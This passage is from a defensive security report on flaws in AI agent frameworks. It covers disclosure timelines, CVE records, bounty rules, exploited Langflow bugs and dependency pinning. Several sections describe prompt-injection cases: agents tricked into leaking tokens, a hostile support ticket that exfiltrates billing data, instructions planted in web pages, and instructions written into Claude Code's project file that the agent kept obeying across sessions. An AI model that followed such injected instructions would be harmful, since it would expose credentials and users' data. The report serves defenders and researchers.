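Results for other kinds of software suggest how well current AI systems might find flaws in agent frameworks. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, reproduced known vulnerabilities in 84.5% of tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. On the different task of finding unknown flaws, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports 41 new vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects. The projects' developers have confirmed 26 and fixed 23.

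Tal expects most important projects to take one to three years to adopt AI systems that find and repair flaws, because human maintainers have to oversee the process. None of the frameworks that Check Point audited appeared to have adopted one. Outsiders can use such systems to search open-source code for flaws without waiting for the maintainers.

### Why different teams find the same flaw

Outside researchers independently found both halves of the LangGraph attack that Porat described. This is unsurprising, because anyone can read the code and the operations most likely to cause harm are well known. LangGraph builds database queries or rebuilds stored objects in fairly few places, so researchers have a short list to check. Published flaws also draw attention to similar code nearby.

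Automated tools overlap for the same reason. All ten real flaws that LLMSmith found in the 20 agents were among AgentFuzz's 34. If two searches were independent, their overlap could be used to estimate the total number of flaws, N:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that each search found, and m is the number that both found. For AgentFuzz and LLMSmith, the formula gives 34 × 10 / 10 = 34, which would mean that AgentFuzz found every flaw, but it missed the one in Devika. The estimate is too low because both tools favor the same easily recognized sinks. Two teams that report the same LangGraph flaw may likewise have missed the same flaws that are harder to find.

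Chance also affects what a search finds. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with the same settings and got 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three runs. Repeating the same search on the same software can therefore reveal flaws that it missed before.

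## How flaws are reported, numbered and fixed

Most researchers who find a flaw in a framework such as LangGraph report it privately to the maintainers and withhold the details until a fix is out, which is called coordinated disclosure. Publishing immediately would warn users, but it would also tell attackers about a flaw that nobody can patch yet. Coordinated disclosure works only if everyone who has found the flaw withholds the details, so if two teams find the same one, both have to wait for the fix.

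### From private report to public notice

The maintainers first try to reproduce the flaw. If they accept the report, they write a fix, get a CVE number, and release the new version with an advisory. The finder usually publishes a full technical account later, once users have had time to upgrade.

Much of this happens on GitHub, where most of these frameworks keep their code. Maintainers can draft an advisory there in private and request a CVE number, because GitHub is one of the organizations authorized to assign them. The CVE record for the flaw in LangGraph's checkpoint loader, CVE-2026-28277, lists GitHub as the assigner. GitHub reserved the number on February 26, 2026, more than three months after the researchers' report, and the record became public on March 5. The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), followed three minutes later. Its GHSA identifier comes from GitHub's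 own numbering system, which also covers advisories that have no CVE number.

The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, acts as a go-between when a finder and a maintainer need one, or when a flaw affects several companies' products. Its policy is to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though it makes exceptions. The center published the note on CrewAI's four flaws.

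Bounty programs collect reports on a company's behalf and often pay for the ones it accepts. LangChain runs one for its open-source projects on the site Intigriti, which checks submissions first. After that check, LangChain aims to validate a critical report within two working days and a low-severity one within 15. By early December 2026, it had received 190 submissions and accepted 25. According to its page, the program offers no bounties, but the page also lists payments totaling $13,250, with an average of $631.

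LangChain rejects reports that come mainly from AI or automated tools unless a person has checked them and they include a working demonstration. Maintainers have good reason for such a rule, because in one test LLMSmith produced about 33 false alarms for every real flaw.

### The LangGraph dates

Porat reported all three LangGraph flaws on November 19, 2025.

| Flaw | Date of fix | Days after report | Fixed version |
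|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite history query | December 10, 2025 | 21 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| Redis history query | February 20, 2026 | 93 | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| Checkpoint loader | March 5, 2026 | 106 | langgraph 1.0.10 |

LangChain was right to fix the query before the loader. The first fix stopped the attack, even though the loader was still unsafe, because the attacker needed the flawed query to deliver hostile bytes to the loader. If LangChain had released the new loader first, the attack would have kept working unless the developer had turned on strict mode, because by default the new loader only warns about unlisted types.

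The loader was also harder to repair without breaking people's workflows. In strict mode, LangGraph builds the list of allowed types from those the developer declared in the workflow, so the developer doesn't have to write it by hand. According to GitHub, this works only if the checkpointer supports it, and a developer's custom loading code can bypass the list. Designing this may have taken some of the 106 days.

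The wait for the Redis fix is harder to justify. The Redis checkpointer had the same mistake as the SQLite one, and the SQLite fix was public for 72 days before the Redis fix came out. Anyone who compared the old and new SQLite code could have seen the mistake and looked for it elsewhere. Porat demonstrated code execution only with SQLite, so the danger to Redis users is less certain.

Porat's full write-up appeared on June 11, 2026, 98 days after the last fix. The delay gave owners time to upgrade, but it also kept them from seeing how the flaws worked together. LangChain had received the reports on a single day, yet its March advisory for the loader doesn't mention the SQLite flaw. An owner who had missed December's update could have read that advisory and seen no reason to upgrade quickly.

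LangChain took less time to publish the flaw in its saving functions, CVE-2025-68664. It received the report on December 4, 2025, and published the flaw 19 days later, on December 23. Cyata's technical account came out before the end of the year, so system owners had at most about a week, over the holidays, between the official notice and a detailed explanation. Publishing the details this soon suits a flaw that affects many features and has a severity score of 9.3, because owners need to understand why they should act quickly, but it also gives attackers those details while many systems remain unpatched.

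In both cases LangChain dealt with the most urgent flaw in about three weeks, which is within CERT's 45 days. The other two LangGraph fixes took more than 90 days.

### When the records disagree

The public records for the loader flaw contradict each other on whether a fix exists. GitHub lists version 1.0.10 of langgraph as fixed. The CVE record, published the same day, contains the sentence "No known patch is public." OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) has the same sentence under a third identifier, in an entry last changed on May 20, more than two months after the fix.

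The CVE text also describes the affected software as LangGraph's SQLite component, while GitHub lists the main langgraph package. Porat's timeline places the fix in a third package, langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1. A scanner may still find the right version in GitHub's structured data, but an employee who searches for the CVE number could conclude that there is nothing to install, or upgrade the wrong package.

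### Flaws without a CVE number

A vulnerability scanner compares the packages and versions on a system with a database of known flaws. Costa found that 167 of the 1,352 advisories for Python packages in the first half of 2026, or 12%, had no CVE number. A scanner that uses only CVE records would miss them all. The share was 20% for AI tools (69 of 347) and 10% for other packages (98 of 1,005). Because so many of the AI advisories concern PraisonAI, that project's practices could explain much of the difference.

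Some of these advisories may get a CVE number later, so six months of data can't establish Costa's claim that they "never" do. Owners can still find advisories without a CVE number by using a scanner that also reads GitHub's free advisory database.

Scanners cannot match a flaw that is in neither database. Microsoft paid $10,000 for the checkpoint flaw in its Agent Framework but issued no CVE, because it received the report before the framework was generally available. *The Runtime Is the Bug* accepts that a flaw in a pre-release product is not evidence of wide exposure, but points out that a missing CVE leaves defenders with less to search for later. Anyone who built an agent on an early version and never upgraded would have no advisory to check the agent against.

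The same article relays The Register's account of a dispute with Google over a component of its Agent Development Kit that was meant for development. Porat and Tal said the component's ability to write files could lead to code execution and expose credentials. Google reportedly disputed the finding at first, then changed the software and paid $3,133.70. The article reports finding no Google advisory that confirmed the whole sequence. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026), also a secondhand account, describes Google's fix as partial.

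Such a component is difficult to deal with partly because its makers expect people to use it only on their own machines, but some developers will put it online. Microsoft has since ruled out bounties for this kind of finding in its own framework. Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* excludes demonstration code, experimental parts and tools for local testing.

Finished agents have the same gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to extract secret keys or tokens from three coding agents that read text from GitHub projects. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. It also added to the security notes in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the finding a known issue that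 it couldn't reproduce, but paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. When customers choose which version to run, a fix protects only those who install it, and people who stayed on an old version might never learn that they were exposed. The lack of notice does less harm when a company hosts the software, as Cloudflare does with Code Mode, because it can fix the service for every customer at once.

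Payments for reported flaws are a poor guide to how serious the flaws are. Anthropic paid $100 for one it rated 9.4 out of 10, while Microsoft's program offers up to $15,000 for a critical deserialization flaw. Microsoft pays only a tenth of the full amount if the report is incomplete. Its program covers Agent Framework but not Semantic Kernel or AutoGen, which many companies still run, though a flaw found in either may qualify for an award under another policy.

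### Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

If the software company reported to LangChain that a hostile ticket had made Tuesday's agent email out another customer's billing details, LangChain would probably reject the report. Its bounty rules cover prompt injection "only when it is the delivery mechanism for exploiting an actual vulnerability" in the framework's code, on the grounds that frameworks are not designed to protect a model from manipulation through its inputs. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* likewise lists prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability" as usually out of scope.

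LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way they permit. If a database account can delete records, the developer should expect the model to delete some. Developers can limit the damage with read-only accounts, access restricted to a single folder, and sandboxes, preferably in combination because each can fail. At the support desk, only the company can remove the agent's email tool or its access to billing records.

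Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, offers some support for this position. In its comparison of CrewAI and AutoGen, which Nguyen and Husain later extended, it traced most of the weaknesses to insecure designs, bad configuration and unsafe tools, and few to the frameworks. But such a comparison is better for finding causes that both frameworks share than mistakes deep in one framework's code. Porat later found four flaws in CrewAI's own tools.

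Some bug hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws, make a similar distinction. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, concedes that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but argues that it is "almost never the root cause" and that the bug to report is whatever lets the injected text do damage. Thacker thinks confusion over this costs bug hunters money and leads developers to fix the wrong things first. Bug hunters can use the distinction to explain why a company should accept a report, though maintainers can also use it to reject one.

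The distinction works well for Semantic Kernel's search filter, where Microsoft could fix the code that mishandled the model's output. It is less helpful for Guan's attacks, which may not involve a faulty line of code. The Next Web objects that a stolen token does the same damage however the attacker got it, and that prompt injection has no established disclosure process.

Researchers and bounty sites have not consistently applied any one rule for what counts as a vulnerability. At least six of AgentLens's 12 CVE records describe a model following malicious instructions. In July 2024 a researcher reported that LangChain's database agent could read and write files, and huntr classed the report as "informative". PALChain also gave a model too much power, but it received several CVE numbers.

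It is more useful to ask who can change whatever turned the injected text into harm. If the framework ran an argument as code, its maintainers can fix that, and every user needs to hear about the new version. If a company connected a harmless email tool to a confidential database, it has to redesign its own agent, and a CVE for the framework would lead other users to look for an upgrade that doesn't exist. Guan's three agents were finished products whose makers had decided how they handled outside text and what they could reach. Those makers could have published advisories without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

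### Flaws that depend on another flaw

Maintainers also have to decide how to handle code that becomes dangerous only after another security failure. LangChain published an advisory for its checkpoint loader even though an attacker would already need write access to storage. But since June 8, 2026, Microsoft's bounty rules for its Agent Framework have excluded pickle reports if the attacker needs write access to the checkpoint store, which Microsoft calls "a trusted data channel". Microsoft considers such a break-in the operator's failure.

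Microsoft has a point, because a framework can't protect a database whose password has leaked. But the LangGraph attack shows the risk of setting aside reports that assume write access, since it needed none. A researcher who knew only about the loader would have had half of a serious attack and would have received no bounty under Microsoft's rules. The attack that Porat and Tal reported on Agent Framework would still qualify, because the framework itself put the hostile content into storage.

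LangChain's program has an exclusion that could cause similar trouble. It rejects flaws that occur only in non-default configurations, though it accepts flaws in configurations that developers commonly use. LangChain accepted the report of the SQLite attack in 2025, but the current rules could be read to include or exclude it, because the attack required an application that let users choose the history filter. Framework flaws often depend on what a developer has built, and nobody has counted how many developers expose that filter.

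Researchers have limited options when LangChain rejects their reports. Participants in its program agree not to discuss vulnerability information without written consent, and the rule as written makes no exception for rejected reports. If maintainers and researchers disagree about whether something is a flaw, the people running the software may never hear about it.

### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

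The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this process compulsory for software and connected devices that companies place on the EU market. Since September 11, 2026, the adopted text has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the act's other duties start on December 11, 2027.

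The 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns of an attack, not when a researcher privately reports a flaw. LangChain knew of no attacks on its checkpoint loader, so even if the act had applied at the time, it would not have shortened the 106-day wait for that fix.

Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who publishes an agent framework has no reporting duty. The act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organizations such as foundations that support projects intended for commercial use. A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, but authorities can't fine it. A company that gives away a framework and sells services around it may count as a full manufacturer, because the act treats an intention to make money this way as a sign of commercial activity. LangChain, which sells hosting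 for agents, could be one such company.

The act also applies to companies that build on someone else's framework. A business that sells a support-desk product with LangGraph inside is the product's manufacturer and must report attacks on it, even when the faulty code is LangChain's. From December 2027 it must also tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds in their component, and share the code for any fix it writes. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff has neither duty, because it has not placed a product on the market.

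## Attacks observed on frameworks in use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. On October 30, 2026, the catalog listed six flaws in Langflow, a web application for building agents visually, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Attacks on Langflow are unusually well documented because several security companies run decoy servers and record what intruders do on them.

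### Two lists of exploited flaws

CISA added the first Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5, 2025, and added five more between March and August 2026. The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity count twelve exploited Langflow flaws on it in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, eleven of them added in 2026.

| Type of mistake | On VulnCheck's list | Also on CISA's list |
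|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 4 | 2 |
| Missing authentication | 2 | 1 |
| Path traversal | 2 | 0 |
| Failure to check where a request came from | 1 | 1 |
| Loading functions from an untrusted source | 1 | 1 |
| Failure to check who may use a record | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 1 | 0 |

At the end of August, VulnCheck saw the first attacks on a thirteenth flaw, CVE-2026-0768. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports more than 360 attempts on decoys in the UK within days, with attackers looking for environment variables, secret keys and remote-login access. Two months later, CISA's list was missing seven of the 13 flaws, including this one, so an owner who relied on it would not have learned about them.

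CISA's list also lags behind VulnCheck's. CISA added one of its six flaws on the same day as VulnCheck, but another 157 days later. VulnCheck listed a third, CVE-2025-34291, on January 23, 2026, and CISA followed on May 21. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), an alert about the same flaw, came out on May 29. A week after the first reports of attacks using CVE-2026-5027, The Stack noted that the flaw was missing from CISA's list, and it was still missing at the end of October. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, so it gains from having the longer list, but an intruder did use CVE-2026-5027 to take over one of its decoys.

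Attackers also target the software around agents. In September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, including flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, and Starlette, a Python library for web services, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Langflow's repeated repairs

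Langflow lets users write their own components in Python and has a function that checks their code. In versions before 1.3.0, this function could run the code it was checking and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could run Python on it (CVE-2025-3248). Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA recorded the vulnerability as missing authentication, while the US National Vulnerability Database classified it as code injection. Both labels fit, since either requiring a login or checking the code without running it would have stopped attackers who had no account.

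Two later flaws involved the same function. CVE-2026-0768 affects versions up to 1.4.2, so servers updated only to the 2025 fix were still exposed. CVE-2026-9198 affects versions up to 1.10.0. IBM (2026), which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, explained in July that a server with default settings gave administrator rights to any caller on the network. Requiring a login therefore gave such servers little protection.

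Langflow also lets people run workflows that their owner has made public, and CVE-2026-33017 allowed strangers to run code through this feature. Langflow later blocked public workflows from using certain components, but IBM (2026) reported on July 14 that the blocklist omitted several components that could run code. Version 1.10.2 fixed the omission. PALChain's blocklists had failed in the same way three years earlier.

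Two more bulletins described incomplete fixes. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, from August, concerns the part of Langflow that offers workflows as tools to other AI programs. Its login check required a key only for certain listed settings, which did not include the default. When a certain optional component was running, the server treated callers without a key as its most privileged user. IBM attributed the flaw to an incomplete fix of an earlier one.

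On October 28, IBM published four more flaws that affect every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two are rated 9.8, and IBM described one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The only fix is version 1.13.0, which came out on October 22 and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still has the flaws. IBM offers no workaround. On October 29, it published CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws.

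Each earlier patch closed one route to a function that runs code, but the default login setting left other routes open. The new default should help more than another such patch. It is unclear from IBM's bulletin whether servers with automatic login already turned off were vulnerable to the October flaws.

### From public notice to first attack

For the five Langflow flaws in the table, the time between publication and the first known attack ranged from less than a day to seven months.

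| Flaw | Public notice | Attacks known by | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | March 16 or 17, 2026 | About 20 hours later | Less than 1 |
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 7, 2025 | April 12, 2025 | 5 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | July 2, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 33 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | March 20, 2026 | August 11, 2026 | 144 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | January 23, 2026 | August 29, 2026 | 218 |

The 20-hour figure comes from decoys run by the security company Sysdig. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* dates the advisory to March 16, and SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the disclosure to March 17. Nobody had published attack code, but Sysdig found that the advisory contained enough detail for attackers to write their own.

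Attackers took far longer to exploit CVE-2026-0768, based on the date of its public record in GCVE (2026) and the date of the first attacks in Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. VulnCheck knew of no public attack code for this flaw either, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. The advisory for CVE-2026-33497 included a working example, yet the first known attacks came almost five months later. These cases are too few, and the delays too varied, for an owner to predict from the advisory how much time there is to upgrade.

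The dates also depend on who was monitoring for attacks and when they checked. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports the first attempt on August 19, five months after the advisory, and treats the gap as time defenders had before attacks began. But CrowdSec had introduced its rule for detecting these requests only on August 3, and VulnCheck had listed the flaw as exploited eight days before CrowdSec's first sighting. For CVE-2026-5027, an intruder was inside VulnCheck's decoy server by May 20, 2026, but VulnCheck did not list the flaw until June 8, the day its staff investigated the server. The first attacks may therefore have come earlier than recorded, so the intervals in the table are upper limits.

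### What intruders did

VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. One went online on May 12, 2026, and eight days later an intruder got in through CVE-2026-5027, which lets an attacker write files to restricted locations on the server. The intruder installed remote-control software and scheduled a script to run every hour. On May 30, another program spent about 20 seconds collecting passwords and keys and sent them to an outside server.

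A different intruder entered another decoy server on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that had been public for more than a year. The server was mining cryptocurrency by the end of May. In June the intruder turned off the server's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to install another program, and then connected from the server to a different machine. Reiter and colleagues conclude that both intruders wanted money, although only the first appeared to be after credentials.

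VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoy servers through three Langflow flaws. Because the company left these servers vulnerable on purpose, the count reflects how often attackers try and is little help in estimating how often they succeed elsewhere. VulnCheck also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still online, but it does not report how many had been compromised.

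CrowdSec collects reports of suspicious requests from machines whose owners share them. Between August 19 and 31, it saw 275 IP addresses probing for CVE-2026-33497, a path traversal flaw that exposes the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with the key can forge an administrator's login. Upgrading doesn't cancel a stolen key, so CrowdSec advises people running Langflow to replace the key as well.

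Most of the activity fell within a few days. Reports peaked at 127 on August 28 and dropped to 17 two days later. CrowdSec thinks the attackers may have been collecting keys for later use, in which case the danger would continue after the probing stopped. It also warns that the number of attackers can't be inferred from the 275 addresses. CrowdSec had further data on 251 of them, and 157 of those belonged to Amazon's data centers in Dublin, where one person can rent many addresses. CrowdSec could not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

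Some attackers used AI themselves. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Sysdig had linked two attacks on the same Langflow server to an operator it calls JADEPUFFER, which attacks using an AI agent. Both attacks began by exploiting CVE-2025-3248. In the second, the operator deployed ransomware designed to encrypt model weights, search indexes and training data. Posts collected by Intruder describe a similar case from November, in which someone using an address that Microsoft had tied to an AI-driven campaign broke into a VulnCheck decoy through the same flaw and looked for keys to AI and cloud services.

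An intruder may also try to use the victim's own agent. Sekoia, a security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, another visual tool for building agents. In October 2026, it reported that an attacker had stolen the server's credentials and then tried to get the agent to help analyze information about other targets. The attacker had already broken in, so they did not need to hide instructions in a document.

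### Why few of the recorded attacks involve a model

In the recorded break-ins, attackers sent requests directly to the server's code, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped them. The attacks in the laboratory experiments, by contrast, worked only if a model read hostile text and followed it. None of the twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list is classified as prompt injection. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that conventional attacks are among the most common across AI infrastructure and "don't need a model to misbehave".

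One of the October flaws more closely resembles the experiments. Someone with a low-privileged account could make Langflow's built-in assistant generate or submit code that runs commands on the server. This flaw was not on CISA's list at the end of October.

The way organizations collect these records also biases them toward attacks on servers. CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE number. If malicious instructions in a ticket cause the support desk's agent to email out billing details, and every component works as designed, there may be no CVE number, so CISA would not list the attack.

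Network sensors have a similar bias. Every Langflow server uses the same URL paths, so CrowdSec can write one rule that detects attacks on any of them. LangGraph is a library inside other companies' applications, and each application has its own paths and forms, so a sensor has no standard request to look for. The lack of recorded attacks on LangGraph's checkpoint flaws is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to exploit them.

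A hostile ticket is even harder to recognize, because the customer submits it through the ordinary form and it looks to a network sensor like any other complaint about an invoice. A decoy may not help either, because an indirect injection works only if an agent reads it, and the decoy's agent won't read the ticket unless someone asks it to summarize tickets. Zenity, which runs such decoys, notes in *Proof Over Prediction* that there are still few designed for AI systems compared with ordinary servers.

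Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes three patterns of attack on decoys of LangChain, Langflow, Flowise and other AI software. One is blind prompt injection. In security, "blind" usually means that the attacker can't see the result directly. The other two, running code through exposed tool servers and stealing credentials from memory, are attacks on the software.

### Prompt injection on the web and in live traffic

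Researchers can search public web pages for planted instructions without waiting for an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

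Many of these injections had aims other than theft, such as protecting a site's content from AI systems (about 4,000), identifying AI visitors (3,000) and improving someone's reputation (1,500). The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. In the web archive, the site's own operator had placed about 81% of the injections. Roughly 70% of the full collection was in parts of the page that visitors don't see, such as comments and technical headers.

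The researchers then tested 13 models in 5,200 trials of a page-summarizing task. Smaller models followed the instructions embedded in the page in up to 8% of trials when they received it as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These rates apply to the crude instructions found on the web, so they don't contradict the much higher success rates of some laboratory attacks designed for a particular agent and goal.

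Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. After checking the context, they rejected about half of the matches, many of which came from tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection. The search would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording or no suspicious phrase at all, such as a false bank account number in an invoice. A public archive also doesn't include the emails, support tickets and internal documents that an office agent mostly reads.

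Check Point's detection rate for long malicious inputs in live traffic rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what it observed in May, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same. Check Point Research considers this consistent with indirect injection becoming a practical threat, because an agent that reads web pages and documents receives hostile text inside long inputs, while attacks typed by a person are usually short.

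That explanation is reasonable, but the figure counts detections, so it doesn't show how many were real attacks or whether any model followed the injected instructions. Check Point adds that inputs were growing as agents took in more outside content, and a longer text gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged one page in a thousand, it would flag about 0.2% of two-page inputs and 1% of ten-page ones. Longer documents could therefore produce a fivefold rise with no increase in attacks. Ruling this out would require checking a sample of each month's flagged inputs by hand.

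The same report cites research that verified ten cases of injection in the wild aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys. These cases are better evidence of malicious intent than the web survey's totals, but the description covers only the attackers' aims, not whether an agent carried them out.

### Instructions that carried over into later sessions

During a breach of Mexican government agencies, an attacker using the coding agent Claude Code pasted hacking instructions into a project file that the agent loads whenever it starts. According to Check Point Research, the agent followed them in every later session, and the attacker didn't have to get around the model's safety rules again. Criminal forums now sell ready-made files for this purpose.

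The case confirms that, outside the laboratory too, an agent can keep following an instruction in a file after the session that put it there has ended. But the attacker was the agent's user and could edit its files freely. A dishonest customer would first have to get Monday's agent to save the instruction. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, most attacks on the strongest models failed at that stage.

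Check Point also describes a worm, or self-spreading program, that installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it moved between machines. The victims had not chosen to install anything in their agents. Check Point says the worm confirms a risk its researchers had demonstrated earlier, when they found that a hidden setting in a project's files could run a command as soon as Claude Code opened the project. That flaw, since patched, was in how Claude Code handled settings and did not depend on the model following instructions in text.

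## How version management affects exposure

In 2026, attackers were still breaking into Langflow servers through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that had been public for more than a year. A new release protects a server only after someone installs it, and a project's rules about versions can delay or prevent the upgrade.

### Ranges, pins and lock files

Developers list the packages their project needs and the versions they will accept. The support desk's developers might accept a version range, such as any version of LangGraph from 1.0 up to but not including 2.0. On a new machine, Python's standard installer, pip, normally picks the newest version in the range. If the machine already has an acceptable version, pip keeps it unless someone asks for an upgrade. The developers could instead pin LangGraph, which means accepting only one version, such as 1.0.8.

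The upper limit comes from a convention called semantic versioning. A change in the first number signals incompatible changes, a change in the second signals new features, and a change in the third signals fixes. The developers exclude 2.0 in the hope of getting fixes without having to rewrite their own code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Java packages that found incompatible changes in smaller releases too, which gives developers a reason to set tighter limits.

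Pip also installs packages that LangGraph needs but the developers never listed, such as langchain-core. These are called transitive dependencies. A lock file records the exact version of every installed package, including the transitive dependencies, so that each new installation matches the last. Each new installation therefore includes any flaws in those versions until somebody updates the file.

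### A range that excludes the fix

LangChain fixed CVE-2025-68664, the flaw in its saving functions, in two versions of langchain-core: 0.3.81 for the older series and 1.2.5 for the newer one. GitLab lists every version before 0.3.81 as affected, and every version from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. Suppose the support desk accepts versions from 1.0 up to but not including 1.2. If A is the set of versions it accepts and F is the set of fixed versions, then

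A = {v : 1.0 ≤ v < 1.2}

F = {v : 0.3.81 ≤ v < 1.0} ∪ {v : v ≥ 1.2.5}

A ∩ F = ∅

The company could run pip's upgrade command every night and never receive the fix. Pip would report no error, because the newest acceptable version would already be installed.

| Rule for langchain-core | Can the project receive the fix? |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1.1.0 | Not until someone changes the pin |
| From 1.0, below 1.2 | Not until someone raises the limit |
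| From 1.0, below 2.0 | Yes, with a new installation or an upgrade |
| From 0.3, below 0.4 | Yes, in version 0.3.81 |
| A lock file that records 1.2.3 | Not until someone updates the lock file |

The fixed versions differ in LangChain's JavaScript library, where GitLab lists 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 for the corresponding flaw. A range from 1.0 to below 1.2 does include a fix there, so a team that uses both languages can't copy its version rules from one to the other.

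A tight version limit on one package can also prevent upgrades to another. LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) requires langchain-core 1.4.7 or later. If the support desk still limits langchain-core to versions below 1.2, pip has to install an older LangGraph. If the developers require version 1.2.24, pip stops with an error that alerts them to the conflict.

### Which LangGraph package to upgrade

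The GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-28277, the flaw in LangGraph's msgpack loader, lists langgraph 1.0.10, but Porat's timeline lists a different package, langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1.

The repair has two parts, the serializer's strict setting and the code in langgraph that works out the permitted types. The serializer is in langgraph-checkpoint, not langgraph, as the package page for langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2 (2026) shows. NewReleases' release notes for test versions of both packages, *langgraph-checkpoint==4.0.1rc1* and *langgraph==1.0.10rc1*, list a merge from a separate copy of the code, which is how GitHub projects usually bring in confidential security work. Owners should therefore have at least langgraph 1.0.10 and langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1, even though the advisory lists only langgraph.

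In March 2026, upgrading langgraph did not guarantee an upgrade of langgraph-checkpoint. Mintlify's *Installation*, a guide from the time of langgraph 1.0.10, says that langgraph accepted any langgraph-checkpoint version from 2.1.0 to below 5.0.0. When pip upgrades a package, it leaves dependencies alone if their installed versions still meet the package's requirements. A machine with langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.1 could therefore have moved to langgraph 1.0.10 and kept the old loader. By November, langgraph 1.2.24 required langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.0 or later, so upgrading to it now brings in both repairs.

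LangChain handled an earlier loader flaw, CVE-2025-64439, more safely in one package. OSV (2025) notes that updating langgraph-api to version 0.5 or later also required the repaired version of langgraph-checkpoint.

| Flaw | Package to upgrade | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier loader flaw (CVE-2025-64439) | langgraph-checkpoint | 3.0.0 |
| SQLite history query | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | 3.0.1 |
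| Redis history query | langgraph-checkpoint-redis | 1.0.2 |
| Cache loader | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.0.0 |
| Msgpack loader | langgraph and langgraph-checkpoint | 1.0.10 and 4.0.1 |
| JSON loader | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.1.1 |

The packages' similar names make them easy to confuse. Version 3.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite contains the fixed query, but version 3.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint still has the last three flaws in the table.

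### The exposure window of a quarterly upgrade

The exposure window is how long an installation runs a vulnerable version. Suppose the software company installed a version of langchain-core vulnerable to CVE-2025-68664 on October 1, 2025, and upgrades all its packages on the first day of each quarter. It would get the fix on January 1, 2026, after an exposure window of 92 days. LangChain published the flaw on December 23, so it would have been public for the last nine of those days.

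The company was lucky to wait only nine days. On the same schedule, it would have installed LangGraph's SQLite fix 22 days after its release and the Redis fix 40 days after. Porat dates the msgpack fix to March 5, the day of the advisory, but the package index shows that langgraph 1.0.10, which contains the fix, came out on February 27. The company would have installed that version 33 days after its release. A team that upgraded every few days could have had it before the advisory appeared.

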